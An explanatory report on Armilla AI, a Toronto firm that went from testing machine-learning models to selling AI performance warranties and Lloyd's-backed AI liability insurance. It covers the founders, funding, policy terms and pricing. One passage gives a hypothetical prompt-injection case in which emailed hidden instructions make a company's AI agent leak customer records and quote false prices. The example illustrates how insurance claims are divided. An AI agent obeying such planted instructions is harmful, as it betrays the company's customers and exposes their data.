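# Armilla AI and its leaders: from testing AI models to insuring them

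## What is Armilla AI, who has led it, and who funds it?

Armilla AI is a Toronto company that sells insurance against the failures of AI systems. Dan Adamson, Karthik Ramakrishnan and Rahm Hafiz founded it in 2020, and Ramakrishnan is the chief executive. Its first product was software for testing machine-learning models. In 2023 it added a warranty on AI products that it had assessed. Since April 2025 it has also sold a liability policy that pays for lawyers and damages, up to a limit, when a customer's AI system makes a costly mistake and someone outside the customer's company sues.

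In February 2024, Air Canada had to honour a refund that its chatbot had apparently made up, as BetaKit reported in *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD*. Ordinary business insurance may neither explicitly include nor exclude such a loss, because insurers wrote most of those policies before generative AI existed. Armilla's policies name AI failures.

### From the customer to the insurers

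Insurers carry the losses on the policies Armilla AI sells. *About Armilla* describes the company as a managing general agent (MGA) and a Lloyd's coverholder. An MGA designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers. Lloyd's of London is an insurance market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, put up the money behind policies, and a coverholder is a firm that Lloyd's allows to issue policies on behalf of its syndicates. An MGA cannot sell policies without capacity, which is the amount of risk that insurers have agreed to carry for it.

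Suppose a software firm sells a loan-screening model to banks, and one bank asks for proof that the firm has insured the model. The firm asks a broker to find cover, and the broker sends an application to Armilla. Armilla's staff then underwrite the risk, which means deciding whether to insure it, at what price and on what conditions. They use a technical evaluation of the model, the firm's governance documents and Armilla's own data on AI lawsuits, incidents and regulation. If the firm accepts the quote, Armilla issues the policy and the firm pays a premium. The broker takes a commission, an MGA normally takes one too, and the rest goes to the insurers. If the bank later sues over bad loans and the policy covers the claim, the insurers pay.

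This division of labour allows a small start-up to enter the business. Insurance favours firms with the largest and most varied pools of risks, but according to *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the firm that sells a policy need not back it with its own balance sheet. A familiar weakness of the arrangement is that an MGA earns more by selling more, while the insurer bears the cost of careless selling. Insurers protect themselves with a contract, the binder, which limits the risks that the MGA may accept in their name, and they can decline to renew it.

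Chaucer, a specialty insurer and subsidiary of China Re (Insurance Journal, 2025), led the binder for Armilla's liability policy at its launch and had earlier sponsored Armilla's application to become a coverholder (Chaucer, 2025). By November 2026, two more insurers, AXIS Capital and Convex, had joined it. In *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*, Armilla identifies all three as Lloyd's underwriters behind the liability policy. Its home page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, attributes the policy to "certain underwriters at Lloyd's" and limits distribution to licensed brokers in the United States and Canada. Armilla lists a fourth company, the reinsurer Greenlight Re, only in its material for brokers, *AI Coverage to Help Your Clients Adopt AI*, probably because that material offers both the liability policy and the warranty, which Greenlight Re has backed since 2023. Swiss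 Re, another early backer of the warranty, is on neither list.

Armilla says it became a coverholder in 2024 and was the first to deal only in AI liability. Lloyd's repeats the claim in its profile *Armilla AI*, but the wording is so close to the company's own marketing that it adds little. The profile is better evidence on the sequence of events. Armilla joined the tenth cohort of Lloyd's Lab, the market's ten-week programme for new products, in 2023. It designed both the warranty and the liability policy there and secured further capacity from syndicates during the programme. An earlier version of the profile listed the company's type as "MGA (planned)".

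### The founders

According to his Festival of Authors biography, *Dan Adamson*, Adamson was chief architect at Medstory, a search start-up that Microsoft acquired. He then founded OutsideIQ, which sold financial institutions AI tools for background checks. The compliance company Exiger bought OutsideIQ in 2017. Hafiz had worked with him at both firms, Borthwick reported in *Startup aims to make it easier to deploy trustworthy and responsible AI* (2021). VentureBeat described Hafiz as a researcher in natural-language processing and a government contractor.

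Ramakrishnan had worked at Deloitte and started two companies before he joined Element AI, a Canadian AI company. There he was a vice-president leading teams that brought its products to market, and he worked with financial institutions and regulators, according to the Y Combinator profile *Armilla AI*. (Y Combinator, a Californian start-up accelerator, took Armilla into its winter 2022 class.) MaRS's *Karthik Ramakrishnan* also lists a role at Perpetua Labs. The founders therefore knew banks and their regulators well, and banks were an obvious first market for a company that tested models. None of the published biographies shows a career in underwriting, and Armilla gained that expertise later through hiring and partners.

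The company came out of stealth in October 2021. In its launch release, Armilla AI named Adamson as chief executive and Ramakrishnan as chief product officer. A Canadian Press story, published on infonews.ca as *New Toronto company can alert firms to unintended consequences in their AI*, and the Y Combinator profile both list Ramakrishnan as chief business officer instead. Hafiz was chief technology officer.

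### The split of 2024

In June 2023 Armilla launched a second line of software, AutoAlign, which fine-tuned language models and put filters around them to block harmful or invented answers. Adamson was still chief executive when Got (2023) covered the launch in *Armilla AI launches AutoAlign product to help enterprises test generative AI*. That September the company announced its warranty, which paid out when models failed.

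In April 2024 Armilla spun off its security business as a new company, AutoAlign, with Adamson as interim chief executive and Hafiz as full-time chief technology officer. Armilla kept the insurance business, and Ramakrishnan took over as its chief executive. BetaKit, in *AutoAlign spins off from Armilla AI, launches firewall solution for LLMs*, first reported that Adamson would also remain head of Armilla, then corrected the story on 23 April after hearing more from the company. He was to keep working at Armilla in some capacity. In announcing the spin-off, AutoAlign wrote only that he would "stay involved with Armilla". The new company took with it an agreement with the accounting firm KPMG in Canada and a product called Sidecar, which runs alongside a language model, rejects faulty responses and has the model correct them.

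Adamson told BetaKit the reason was that Armilla had received advice to avoid "having one company insure models that they also secured". He gave VentureBeat the same reason, describing an "inherent conflict" between protecting AI systems and insuring them.

He did not explain the conflict, but it is easy to infer. An insurer wants an honest estimate of how likely a model is to fail, but a firm that has sold the customer a firewall for that model has a reason to estimate low, because a high estimate reflects badly on the firewall. The firm might also be tempted to make the firewall a condition of cover, and a dispute over a claim could depend on whether its own software had worked. The combination is not improper in itself. Boiler insurers have inspected boilers since the nineteenth century, and some cyber insurers supply security monitoring to their policyholders. Armilla's position was more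 delicate because other companies would cover the losses on the risks it priced, and they relied on its assessment.

The split removed the sale of protection but not the sale of assessments. Hemmadi (2024), in *Armilla AI hires TD executive as it chases insurance business*, found that AI companies were sending Armilla their products for a stamp of approval while Armilla sold warranties to large firms buying such tools. In January 2026, Armilla still included what it called independent certification of the AI system with every policy (Armilla AI, 2026). The certifier is independent of the developer but has a policy to sell. The milder form of this conflict is partly self-correcting, because an MGA whose assessments are too generous will eventually cost its insurers money and lose their backing.

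By Adamson's account, Ramakrishnan became chief executive in April 2024, but a warranty release of 28 September 2023 had already called him "co-founder and CEO of Armilla Assurance" (Armilla Assurance, 2023). The dates differ because for part of 2023 the founders presented the insurance venture as a separate business, which Ramakrishnan headed while Adamson ran the parent, Armilla AI. Armilla Assurance had its own web address, armilla.insure. The Festival of Authors biography, which is undated but evidently from before the split, describes Adamson as chief executive of Armilla AI and adds that he "also co-founded Armilla Assurance, offering innovative insurance for AI".

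In another version of the release, dated 2 October 2023 on the company's website, Armilla (2023) dropped the word "Assurance" throughout and called Ramakrishnan chief executive of "Armilla". By December, Armilla AI (2023) was describing the warranty as its own. It is unclear whether Armilla Assurance was ever a separate legal company, but Adamson's later description of two businesses "under one roof" suggests a division with its own brand. The present arrangement is more formal because the coverholder has a distinct legal name, Armilla Insurance Services Inc., which Armilla used when it launched a joint product with Chaucer in February 2026.

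The handover at Armilla AI probably took place before the April announcement. Armilla AI (2024), a funding release from February of that year, lists Ramakrishnan as chief executive, and Hemmadi dates Hafiz's departure to the start of 2024.

Adamson now runs AutoAlign, and nothing suggests that he still works at Armilla. The Y Combinator profile describes his time as co-founder in the past tense, and Armilla's team list does not include him. He may still hold shares, but Armilla does not publish its ownership. AutoAlign has since moved away from the business that prompted the split. Field Technologies Online's *AutoAlign Unveils 'Visor', The AI Assistant Revolutionizing Industrial Operations, At Hannover Messe* (2025) reports the launch of an assistant for factory and field technicians who wear smart glasses. AutoAlign's entry in the provincial trade directory, Source from Ontario's *AutoAlign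 AI*, now leads with that product.

### The team under Ramakrishnan

Ramakrishnan's first senior hires brought insurance experience that the founders lacked. Jerry Gupta joined in early 2024 from Swiss Re, where he had helped shape the warranty. In October 2024 the company appointed Baiju Devani to replace Hafiz as head of technology (Armilla AI, 2024). Devani had led AI engineering at TD Bank and before that was chief data officer at the Canadian arm of the insurer Aviva. Ramakrishnan counted 13 full-time employees in February 2024 and expected to add about five more that year, but Hemmadi reported 12 in October.

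A year later Ramakrishnan had to decide what kind of company Armilla should be. *Virtually Guaranteed by Armilla AI* (2025), a teaching case by Nuria Teodorescu and Romel Mostafa from the Ivey business school's Lawrence National Centre for Policy and Management, is about that decision. In the case he has three products at different stages of maturity, and he must choose whether to concentrate on AI assurance, the proven one, invest in the newer insurance market, or attempt both. By November 2026 the company had chosen insurance, at least in how it described itself: "One focus: AI liability."

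The team that Armilla listed that month fits the description. It has five members:

- Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive.
- Philip Dawson, head of distribution. In insurance, distribution means getting policies to customers, which for Armilla means working through brokers.
- Geoff MacGregor, head of strategy and operations.
- Andrew Correll, director of underwriting, the function that decides which AI systems Armilla will insure and on what terms.
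- Alec Eyre, head of product and technology.

Armilla publishes these titles without biographies, saying only that its people come from Element AI, the Responsible AI Institute (a non-profit that certifies AI systems), Deloitte, insurers and brokerages. Ramakrishnan is the only founder left on the list. Gupta and Devani are not on it, although Araullo (2026), in *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, quoted Devani as chief technology officer as late as February 2026. Araullo also wrongly called Devani a co-founder; Devani joined four years after the founding. Armilla has had at least three heads of technology in about three years, which is a fair amount of turnover for a company that asks insurers to rely on its technical judgement.

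### The money

Armilla has announced two rounds of investment. The first, of $1.5 million, came with its launch in October 2021. The investors included Naval Ravikant's Spearhead fund, Two Small Fish Ventures, C2 Ventures and, personally, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who founded the Mila AI institute in Quebec. Bengio is among the best-known advocates of AI regulation, and news stories about Armilla have emphasized his involvement ever since. He invested when Armilla was a testing company, before it offered insurance.

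The second was a seed round, which Armilla closed in December 2023 and announced in February 2024. Mistral Venture Partners led it. MS&AD Ventures, SixThirty Ventures, Morgan Creek Digital and Y Combinator took part, along with Greenlight Re and Chaucer, two of the companies backing the warranty.

Published figures for the size of the seed round disagree. Armilla wrote "$4.5M" without naming a currency. Insurtech Insights' *Armilla AI Raises US$4.5 Million Seed Funding Round to Mitigate AI Risks* reports this as US dollars. *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding*, from the law firm Torys, and *Armilla AI Inc*, from the investment database Preqin, report it as Canadian dollars. BetaKit gives C$6 million and converts it to US$4.5 million, which matches the exchange rate of the time, so the sources disagree only on whether the 4.5 million was in US or Canadian dollars.

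The $4.5 million seed round was almost certainly in US dollars. Ramakrishnan told Hemmadi in October 2024 that the company had raised about US$5.5 million in all. If the seed round had been C$4.5 million, or roughly US$3.4 million, the total would be only US$4.9 million even if the $1.5 million raised in 2021 was in US dollars. A seed round of US$4.5 million brings the total close to Ramakrishnan's figure, and closest if the 2021 money was in Canadian dollars. BetaKit put Armilla's total funding at US$7 million in February 2024 and at C$7 million in April. The April figure, about US$5.3 million, is the one consistent with Ramakrishnan's.

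A larger error dates from January 2026, when FinTech Global published *Armilla AI raises $25m to expand AI liability coverage* (2026). No such funding round took place. FinTech Global cited FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M as Traditional Insurers Retreat* (2026), a reprint of Armilla's own release about the maximum that a policy will pay to one organisation. Somebody evidently misread "raises" in the headline. The mistake has since spread to company databases. VCBacked's *Armilla AI* lists a $25 million venture round in January 2026 and gives the same amount as the company's total funding.

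Armilla's promise to pay claims is credible only because of its insurers' capital. The US$25 million limit applies to all of one policyholder's claims combined, and paying it in full would take more than four times the total investment that Ramakrishnan had reported by October 2024.

Chaucer is both an investor in Armilla and an insurer backing its policies. It acquired its stake in the seed round, sponsored Armilla's entry to Lloyd's, helped design the liability policy and led the binder behind it. Armilla's publicity repeatedly quotes praise from Chaucer's executives, which should be read as praise from a shareholder. Chaucer also risks its own money on each policy it backs, which is a better reason to take its confidence seriously than anything in a press release. AXIS Capital and Convex also provide capacity but are not on Armilla's list of investors, so their backing is a more independent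 endorsement.

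## How did a model-testing company come to guarantee AI products?

Armilla launched in October 2021 with software that tested machine-learning models before and after companies deployed them. Banks had the most models to check. Ramakrishnan told the Canadian Press in the infonews.ca story that banks had been building models for more than 20 years but tested each one by hand. This took six months to a year per model, and an average-sized bank had more than 400 models.

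The platform automated the work. Armilla AI's launch release listed more than 50 tests for accuracy, robustness (whether a model still works when its inputs are unusual or slightly altered), bias against particular groups, and drift (a change in the incoming data over time, which can make a model less accurate even if no one alters it). A component called FingerPrint searched for the most sensitive parts of a model so that the customer could monitor them in live use. The software logged every test, fault and repair, and data scientists, compliance staff and executives all worked from the same results. Adamson acknowledged to Borthwick that many rivals sold tools for bias or for explaining a model's decisions, but Armilla's selling point was that it combined them.

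Armilla ran its platform's bias tests on a public data set about lending in Germany. The bank behind the data had not wanted its system to discriminate against new immigrants, so it had deleted the column on immigration status. The system still discriminated because the bank had kept information on housing, including whether people lived in apartment buildings, which tracked immigration status closely enough to substitute for it. In the launch release, Ramakrishnan cited bias against new immigrants in credit decisions, probably from the same exercise, and models that charged single women more for home insurance. He did not name the insurer or give the size of the overcharge. The German example illustrates the method well, but it is little evidence of what the software found for paying customers.

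In September 2022 Armilla announced a research partnership with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. They planned to work on new ways to detect and reduce bias, and on tests for newer kinds of machine-learning system. Armilla AI (2022) gave no budget or timetable and described the partnership partly as a way to deepen its network. Bengio, Mila's scientific director, praised Armilla in the announcement, which did not mention that he was also an investor in the company.

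### From test results to insurance

Armilla AI now says its move into insurance grew out of its testing. According to the company, more than 500 evaluations showed its staff where AI systems fail in use and how rarely existing insurance paid for those failures. *From Audit to Insurance* (Dawson, 2026) gives much the same account. Both accounts date from after the company had insurance to sell, but the reasoning is plausible. A test report describes how a model behaved during the test, and its list of faults may well make a buyer more nervous. It provides no compensation if the model fails later.

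Testing also produced some of the data an insurer needs to set a price. Insurers normally estimate losses from years of past claims, but there were few for AI. Ramakrishnan told Reuters (2025) that Armilla's test data showed how likely a model was to fail in a particular use and what the failure might cost. Tests are decent evidence of how often a model errs, but much weaker evidence of what an error will cost.

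The demand came from purchasing departments. In an interview for the Responsible AI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), Dawson, then Armilla's head of AI policy, said that pressure from corporate buyers drove responsible AI "much more than regulation". Large companies had begun to ask AI vendors for independent assessments, and a vendor that could also offer a guarantee had a sales advantage.

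By early 2023 Armilla was pitching to the insurance market. Applications for the tenth cohort of Lloyd's Lab closed on 12 February, according to *Our tenth cohort* (Lloyd's), and shortlisted companies pitched on 23 March. Lloyd's (2023) chose 13 companies from more than 200 applicants and put Armilla in the group for European digital and climate products, even though it was a Toronto firm. The programme began on 24 April and offered mentors from the market and contact with possible trading partners and investors. This was valuable to Armilla, which knew a lot about models but very little about insurance. Twelve weeks after the Lab's demonstration day on 5 July, Armilla announced the warranty it had designed there.

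### How the warranty works

A performance warranty is a promise to compensate the buyer of an AI product if it misses agreed performance targets. Armilla named its version Armilla Guaranteed. The fullest account of the terms comes from an American wholesale broker, in One80 Intermediaries' *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024). On those terms, which One80 described as subject to change, a warranty worked like this:

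1. Armilla assessed the vendor's model for performance, fairness, robustness and security. Armilla wrote at the launch that this took "just a few hours". The fee was $10,000 to $20,000, and one fee was enough even if several customers bought the same model.
2. A model that passed received the "Armilla Verified" badge. The vendor got a detailed internal report with suggested fixes and a public report to show customers, according to Armilla AI's *Solutions for AI assessment & risk transfer*.
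3. An appendix to the warranty set out the targets, such as a minimum accuracy.
4. The buyer received a one-year, renewable warranty. The premium was 3% to 5% of the model's subscription price.
5. If the model missed a target in use, the buyer first had to tell the vendor and allow it time for repairs. If the repairs failed, the buyer filed a claim with Armilla, along with the data needed to reproduce the fault and access to the version of the model in use.
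6. Armilla checked the claim and paid the buyer directly, up to the annual cost of the model and with no deductible.

Each contract could pay at most $1 million, and all the warranties on one model could pay at most $3 million combined. The combined cap limited the insurers' losses if a fault in a popular product affected every buyer at once.

The warranty's broad exclusions included cyberattacks, outages, regulators' actions and failures that followed the vendor's own changes to the model. The warranty also did not apply if the buyer's data were "missing, inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading" compared with the data Armilla had tested. It is unclear how that clause would apply to drift, one of the most likely reasons for a tested model to fail later.

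Ramakrishnan told BetaKit that the warranty would, hypothetically, have covered the error by Air Canada's chatbot. That looks optimistic under One80's terms. The warranty paid when a model missed an agreed target, and if that target was an accuracy rate, one wrong answer would barely change it. Even if the chatbot had missed its target, the airline would have recovered at most a year's cost of the chatbot, regardless of how much the mistake had cost.

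Chaucer, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re backed the warranty at launch. Swiss Re and Greenlight Re are reinsurers, which mostly insure other insurers. Greenlight Re took part through Syndicate 3456, a Lloyd's syndicate that its group finances entirely, according to Greenlight Re's *Innovations*. The launch release did not include each backer's share of the risk.

Armilla's launch customer was BUDDI AI, whose software reads patient charts and assigns the codes that hospitals use for billing. BUDDI AI guaranteed that the software would code more than 70% of a hospital's charts each month at 95% accuracy. For a hospital with 10,000 charts a month, the software would have to code more than 7,000. If accuracy means the share of charts without a mistake, about 350 of those could be wrong without breaching the guarantee. The volume target matters because the software could otherwise meet the accuracy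 target by coding only the easy charts and leaving the rest to staff. Ram Swaminathan, BUDDI AI's chief executive, said the warranty had helped greatly "in cutting the sales cycles with hospitals".

### What a refund leaves out

A refund can fall far short of a customer's losses. In an invented example, a billing company pays $200,000 a year for medical coding software, which it uses for several clinics. At One80's rates, the warranty costs $6,000 to $10,000. After a few months, the software's accuracy falls well below the target and the vendor cannot fix it. Health insurers reject so many bills that the clinics lose $1 million, which the clinics demand from the billing company. The warranty refunds the $200,000, but the billing company still has to cover the other $800,000 and its legal fees.

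A customer in that position needs liability insurance of the kind that Armilla began selling in April 2025.

The law may help to explain why the warranty was so narrow. In *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees*, Selarnick and Hoffnagle (2025) describe such guarantees as a legal grey area in the United States. A state regulator may treat a guarantee as insurance, which only a licensed company can sell, if it is more than incidental to the seller's main business or covers risks outside the seller's control. The two lawyers advise sellers to keep the limits close to the price of the product and to avoid charging a separate fee. Armilla kept its limit close to the product's price but charged a separate premium. It also worded the warranty as a promise about its own work, "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy of the AI Verification Services". This wording probably had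 a legal purpose, because Armilla controls the quality of its tests but not the vendor's model.

Newer warranties may pay more. In November 2025 Armilla AI (2025) announced one for MKIII, whose model predicts loan defaults for credit unions. The warranty pays compensation for "verified losses" if the model's accuracy falls below a set threshold. That sounds broader than a refund, though the announcement gave no limit. Armilla's home page describes MKIII's warranty as "insured through Armilla's CLIP". CLIP presumably stands for contractual liability insurance policy, the warranty trade's usual name for insurance that repays a company for what it owes under its own guarantees. If so, the vendor makes the promise and the insurers cover what the vendor owes, which is legally simpler.

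### Munich Re's earlier guarantee

Insured guarantees of AI models' performance existed before Armilla's warranty, which One80 Intermediaries advertised as "first of its kind". The German reinsurer Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for an anti-fraud model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and now sells this kind of cover as aiSure. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023) described the basic product to American actuaries three months before Armilla's launch. An AI company guarantees its model's performance, and Munich Re insures the company against the payouts. The broker Superscript (2023) was already offering aiSure guarantees in May of that year.

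Munich Re's version could also pay for more than Armilla's original warranty, which returned the price of the software. In Munich Re's example, a vendor guarantees that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and Munich Re pays for the losses from any fraud the model misses. The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* reported that the insurer Mosaic has since joined with aiSure to offer up to €15 million for defined performance failures. Armilla's limit in 2024 was $1 million per contract.

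Armilla mostly added packaging, in the form of a badge, a public report and a simple promise of a refund that a small vendor could show a customer. Munich Re tests the models and carries the losses from a bad assessment itself, whereas Armilla does its own testing but its backers carry the losses.

### Who checks the assessor?

Under One80's terms, Armilla tested the model, sold the guarantee and then decided whether the buyer's claim was valid. One80's summary mentions no independent party to review that decision. Armilla needs to keep its insurers, which gives it some reason to test carefully but does little to help a buyer whose claim it rejects.

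AIUC, a rival start-up, has made independence part of its pitch. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars, and that AI agents need the same. Armilla is independent in one respect, since it does not build the models it assesses. AIUC sells liability cover alongside audits to its own standard, so it faces much the same question about its independence as Armilla. UL, which tests electrical appliances, is a respectable precedent for insurers' involvement in testing. It grew out of the insurance industry, which has good reason to want honest tests because it pays for fire damage.

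Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute was more sceptical on a panel with Dawson in February 2026. According to the summary in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026), he argued that without standards for rigorous audits, outside assessment of AI would probably become a box-ticking exercise in which assessors compete on price. He thought the insurance market might be the place to set those standards.

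Armilla's partial answer is to involve other assessors. In December 2023 Armilla AI (2023) announced that members of the Responsible AI Institute could combine the institute's own product assessment with an Armilla warranty. The institute was not very independent of Armilla. It had given Armilla an award for the warranty that year, Armilla was a member by 2024, and some of Armilla's team had come from the institute. Eticas, an AI auditing firm that had become a partner by March 2026, has an established auditing practice, though it also gains from the partnership. In written answers after the February panel, the panellists accepted that the insured company could supply the technical evaluation instead of the insurer. A second assessment of the same model lets the insurers compare it with Armilla's, but it does not settle who should judge a disputed claim.

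A paid claim would be the best evidence that the warranty works, but no payout appears to be public. Perhaps the models performed well, vendors fixed the faults in time, or Armilla has sold few warranties. Armilla AI's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* quotes customers who talk about sales. Private AI, which strips personal details from data, found the warranty useful in talks with large companies. Accend, which uses language models to assess risk, needed an independent audit to bid for work from a large fintech.

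Armilla still offered the warranty in November 2026. Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* lists Chaucer and Greenlight Re as the warranty's backers. Another of the company's pages still listed Swiss Re in October, so Swiss Re may have withdrawn, or Armilla may have updated only one of the pages.

The warranty never became the company's main business. In November 2026 Armilla's home page led with liability insurance, and the warranty appeared there only in the MKIII story and a testimonial from Private AI.

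## What does Armilla's liability policy cover, and how is the risk priced?

Armilla's liability policy pays for lawyers and damages when a third party sues over an AI failure. Armilla sells it both to companies that build AI and to companies that only use it. When the policy launched in April 2025, Chaucer offered it to customers in the United States and covered claims from anywhere in the world. An Armilla representative told Insurance Journal that launches in Britain and the European Union would follow, but in November 2026 Armilla still listed only American and Canadian brokers.

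### What triggers a payment

The policy pays out for an AI system's mistake only if the insurer judges that the system has performed below initial expectations, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times report that Armilla AI reprinted. Armilla's example was a chatbot that gave correct information 95% of the time at first but only 85% later.

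In that example the error rate rises from 5% to 15%, and the policy could pay. But a customer harmed by an error within the original 5% rate can sue too, and on this account the policy would not pay for that claim. Armilla told the newspaper that it would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected. To claim, the airline would have needed evidence that the chatbot had fallen short of an earlier standard, as well as proof that it had invented a discount.

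In *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer* (2025), Armilla AI made the trigger sound broader by including hallucinations and critical errors that lead to damages, without mentioning a decline from an earlier level.

By November 2026, Armilla was using the term "Model Metric", apparently for a performance measure written into the policy. In one of its example scenarios, an AI agent that places orders for a procurement firm falls below its accuracy metric and orders from the wrong suppliers. The policy covers the clients' claims for their extra costs. In another, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy the retailer does not offer, customers bring a class action, and the insurers pay the settlement above the deductible. Armilla mentions no metric in the second scenario, so either the trigger has become broader since 2025 or the scenario leaves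 out a condition.

The usual alternative is technology errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers claims that a firm's technology or services failed a customer. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, told the Financial Times that such a policy might pay up to $5 million overall but only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. Her colleague Logan Payne said it would not normally cover errors that develop as a model changes over time. Both brokers have a commercial interest in the comparison because Lockton sells Armilla's products.

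Armilla's liability policy, like E&O insurance, requires a claim from a third party. Outsiders sometimes confuse it with the warranty. Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners gave a description that fits only the warranty when he told Weldon (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*, that Armilla's product pays when a chatbot operates outside its defined parameters and causes a loss, whereas under E&O insurance the customer would have to sue.

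### Six kinds of loss

In January 2026 Armilla raised its limits and widened the policy. Armilla AI named six kinds of loss:

- **Model errors:** financial losses to third parties from hallucinations, inaccuracies, drift or measurable underperformance.
- **Model outputs:** claims over harmful or misleading content, including defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets or confidential information.
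- **Agent failures:** claims over an AI agent's wrong decisions, improper use of tools, or failure to refer a problem to a person.
- **Privacy:** claims and regulatory investigations after a model reveals data that nobody has broken in to steal.
- **Property damage:** damage that AI-enabled automation or agents do to other people's property.
- **Regulatory violations:** defence costs under laws such as the EU AI Act and the Colorado AI Act, plus any fines that the law allows a company to insure.

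The policy pays at most US$5 million per model and US$25 million across all of one customer's claims, so a company with a single AI model can get only a fifth of the overall limit. Armilla does not explain whether two chatbots built on the same underlying language model count as one model or two.

The list of six kinds of loss doesn't mention physical injury. Yet Armilla wrote in January that the policy now included traditional general liability coverages, which normally insure a business against injuring people as well as damaging their property. Armilla also named healthcare as a priority sector in January but no longer listed it by November. The company may only have edited the page, but a hospital should ask whether the policy covers injuries to patients.

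It is also unclear whether the policy covers copyright infringement. The company description below Dawson's March 2026 article lists intellectual-property infringement among the risks Armilla insures. The six kinds of loss, however, include trade secrets but not copyright or patents.

### What the public wording can establish

Armilla describes the policy as "all risks", an insurance term for cover against every loss that the contract does not exclude. The exclusions therefore matter more than the list of examples, but Armilla does not appear to have published them or the contract. Armilla states on its website that the descriptions of coverage there do not modify the actual policy.

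The same notice limits sales to surplus lines brokers, who place risks with insurers outside a state's ordinary licensing system. Those insurers have more freedom over policy wording and price, which suits a new kind of risk. If one of them fails, state guarantee funds generally do not protect its customers, although Lloyd's keeps its own central fund.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic outside comparison. It sets 55 AI-related threats against 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as "affirmative" if public material named the threat or used wording broad enough to capture it, "silent" if payment would depend on contested wording, "excluded", or "no public position". They discussed their disagreements and chose the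 more cautious code if they still disagreed.

The study coded Armilla's liability policy as affirmatively covering 30 of the 55 threats, including hallucination, drift, bias and intellectual-property infringement, but not deepfake fraud or "shadow AI" (employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval). No product in the study affirmatively covered shadow AI, even though it is a common way for companies to take on AI risks they have not assessed.

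The study measures what insurers claim in public. Its rules require an affirmative code if a product page names hallucination, whatever the contract might add, so Leung and colleagues call their totals an upper bound. Under Armilla's trigger, for example, a policy can name hallucination but pay only if the model hallucinates more than expected.

### How Vanguard AI divides a loss

One incident can involve several policies. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four such losses: a deepfake payment fraud, an AI-related data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Hinton (2026) pointed out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they did not say which policy would pay for each.

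In February 2026, Chaucer and Armilla introduced Vanguard AI, a pair of policies with rules for dividing claims between them. According to Chaucer, its cyber and technology errors and omissions (E&O) policy is the first to cover data breaches, ransomware, outages, business interruption and failures of technology services. Armilla's policy covers wrong outputs, underperformance and the actions of AI agents where no cyber event has occurred. If an incident involves both, the rules divide the claim by type of harm. The policies have separate limits, $10 million for cyber losses and $25 million or more for AI losses, so a large AI claim does not reduce the cover available for a ransomware attack.

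Suppose an attacker emails a company hidden instructions that make its AI agent send customer records to the attacker and quote false prices to other customers. Chaucer's policy would probably pay for the stolen records and Armilla's for the claims over the prices. This is an inference, because the two companies have not published their rules. Leung and colleagues expect cyber insurance to remain the main cover for attacks of this kind, with AI policies as a supplement.

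The deepfake fraud is the hardest of AXA XL's four losses to fit under Vanguard AI, because the customer's own AI has not failed and the fraud doesn't require anyone to break into the customer's systems. It may belong under a crime policy instead.

Chaucer has money at risk on both sides, which should reduce disputes over who pays. But AXIS Capital and Convex also back Armilla's policy, and they have an interest in which side pays. Armilla advises AI vendors to ask whether their policy defines how "caused by AI" is decided or leaves the insurer to decide when a claim is made. Buyers of Armilla's policy have reason to ask Armilla the same question, since the Financial Times reported that the insurer judges whether a model has underperformed.

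### Pricing without years of claims

Ramakrishnan argues that Armilla can do without a long claims record because its tests examine the source of the risk. "We can project out the probability of that model failing," he told Thaler in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*.

Armilla bases the price mainly on its technical evaluation of the model, which it can compare with 500 or more earlier evaluations. In Armilla AI (2024), Ramakrishnan called robustness the most important thing to test. He said a model that copes with data unlike its training data is less risky than one that "loses its mind". Robustness tests suit a policy that pays for underperformance, because drift exposes a model to unfamiliar data.

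Armilla's underwriters use the customer's governance documents, which can show who may change a model and who monitors it. They also use Armilla's records of lawsuits and incidents, and outside certification, including evidence that a company follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

Armilla's head of distribution has been more cautious about the data. In *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, Dawson and Wahl (2026) summarised a paper by Miranda Bogen and Tina Park of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy non-profit. Dawson and Wahl wrote that actuaries must often rely on "assumptions and proxy data" where loss records are thin, and that underwriters work case by case because data remain scarce across the field. Ramakrishnan also told Drabik, in *Insurance for AI?*, that confidence in predicting how a model will fail requires "a lot of data".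 These statements are consistent if Armilla's tests serve as the proxy data, but the tests can support only part of the price.

An invented example shows which part. A company's chatbot handles 1 million conversations a year and makes an error in 1% of them. One error in 10,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000. The expected annual loss is:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1/10,000 × $50,000 = $50,000

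If the insurers plan to spend 60% of premiums on claims, they need to charge about $83,000. Testing can narrow the error rate, but not the share of errors that lead to claims or the cost of each claim. Changing the assumptions shows how much this matters:

| Assumption changed | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|
| Error rate between 0.8% and 1.2% | $40,000 to $60,000 |
| One claim per 1,000 errors | $500,000 |
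| One claim per 1,000 errors, at $500,000 per claim | $5 million |

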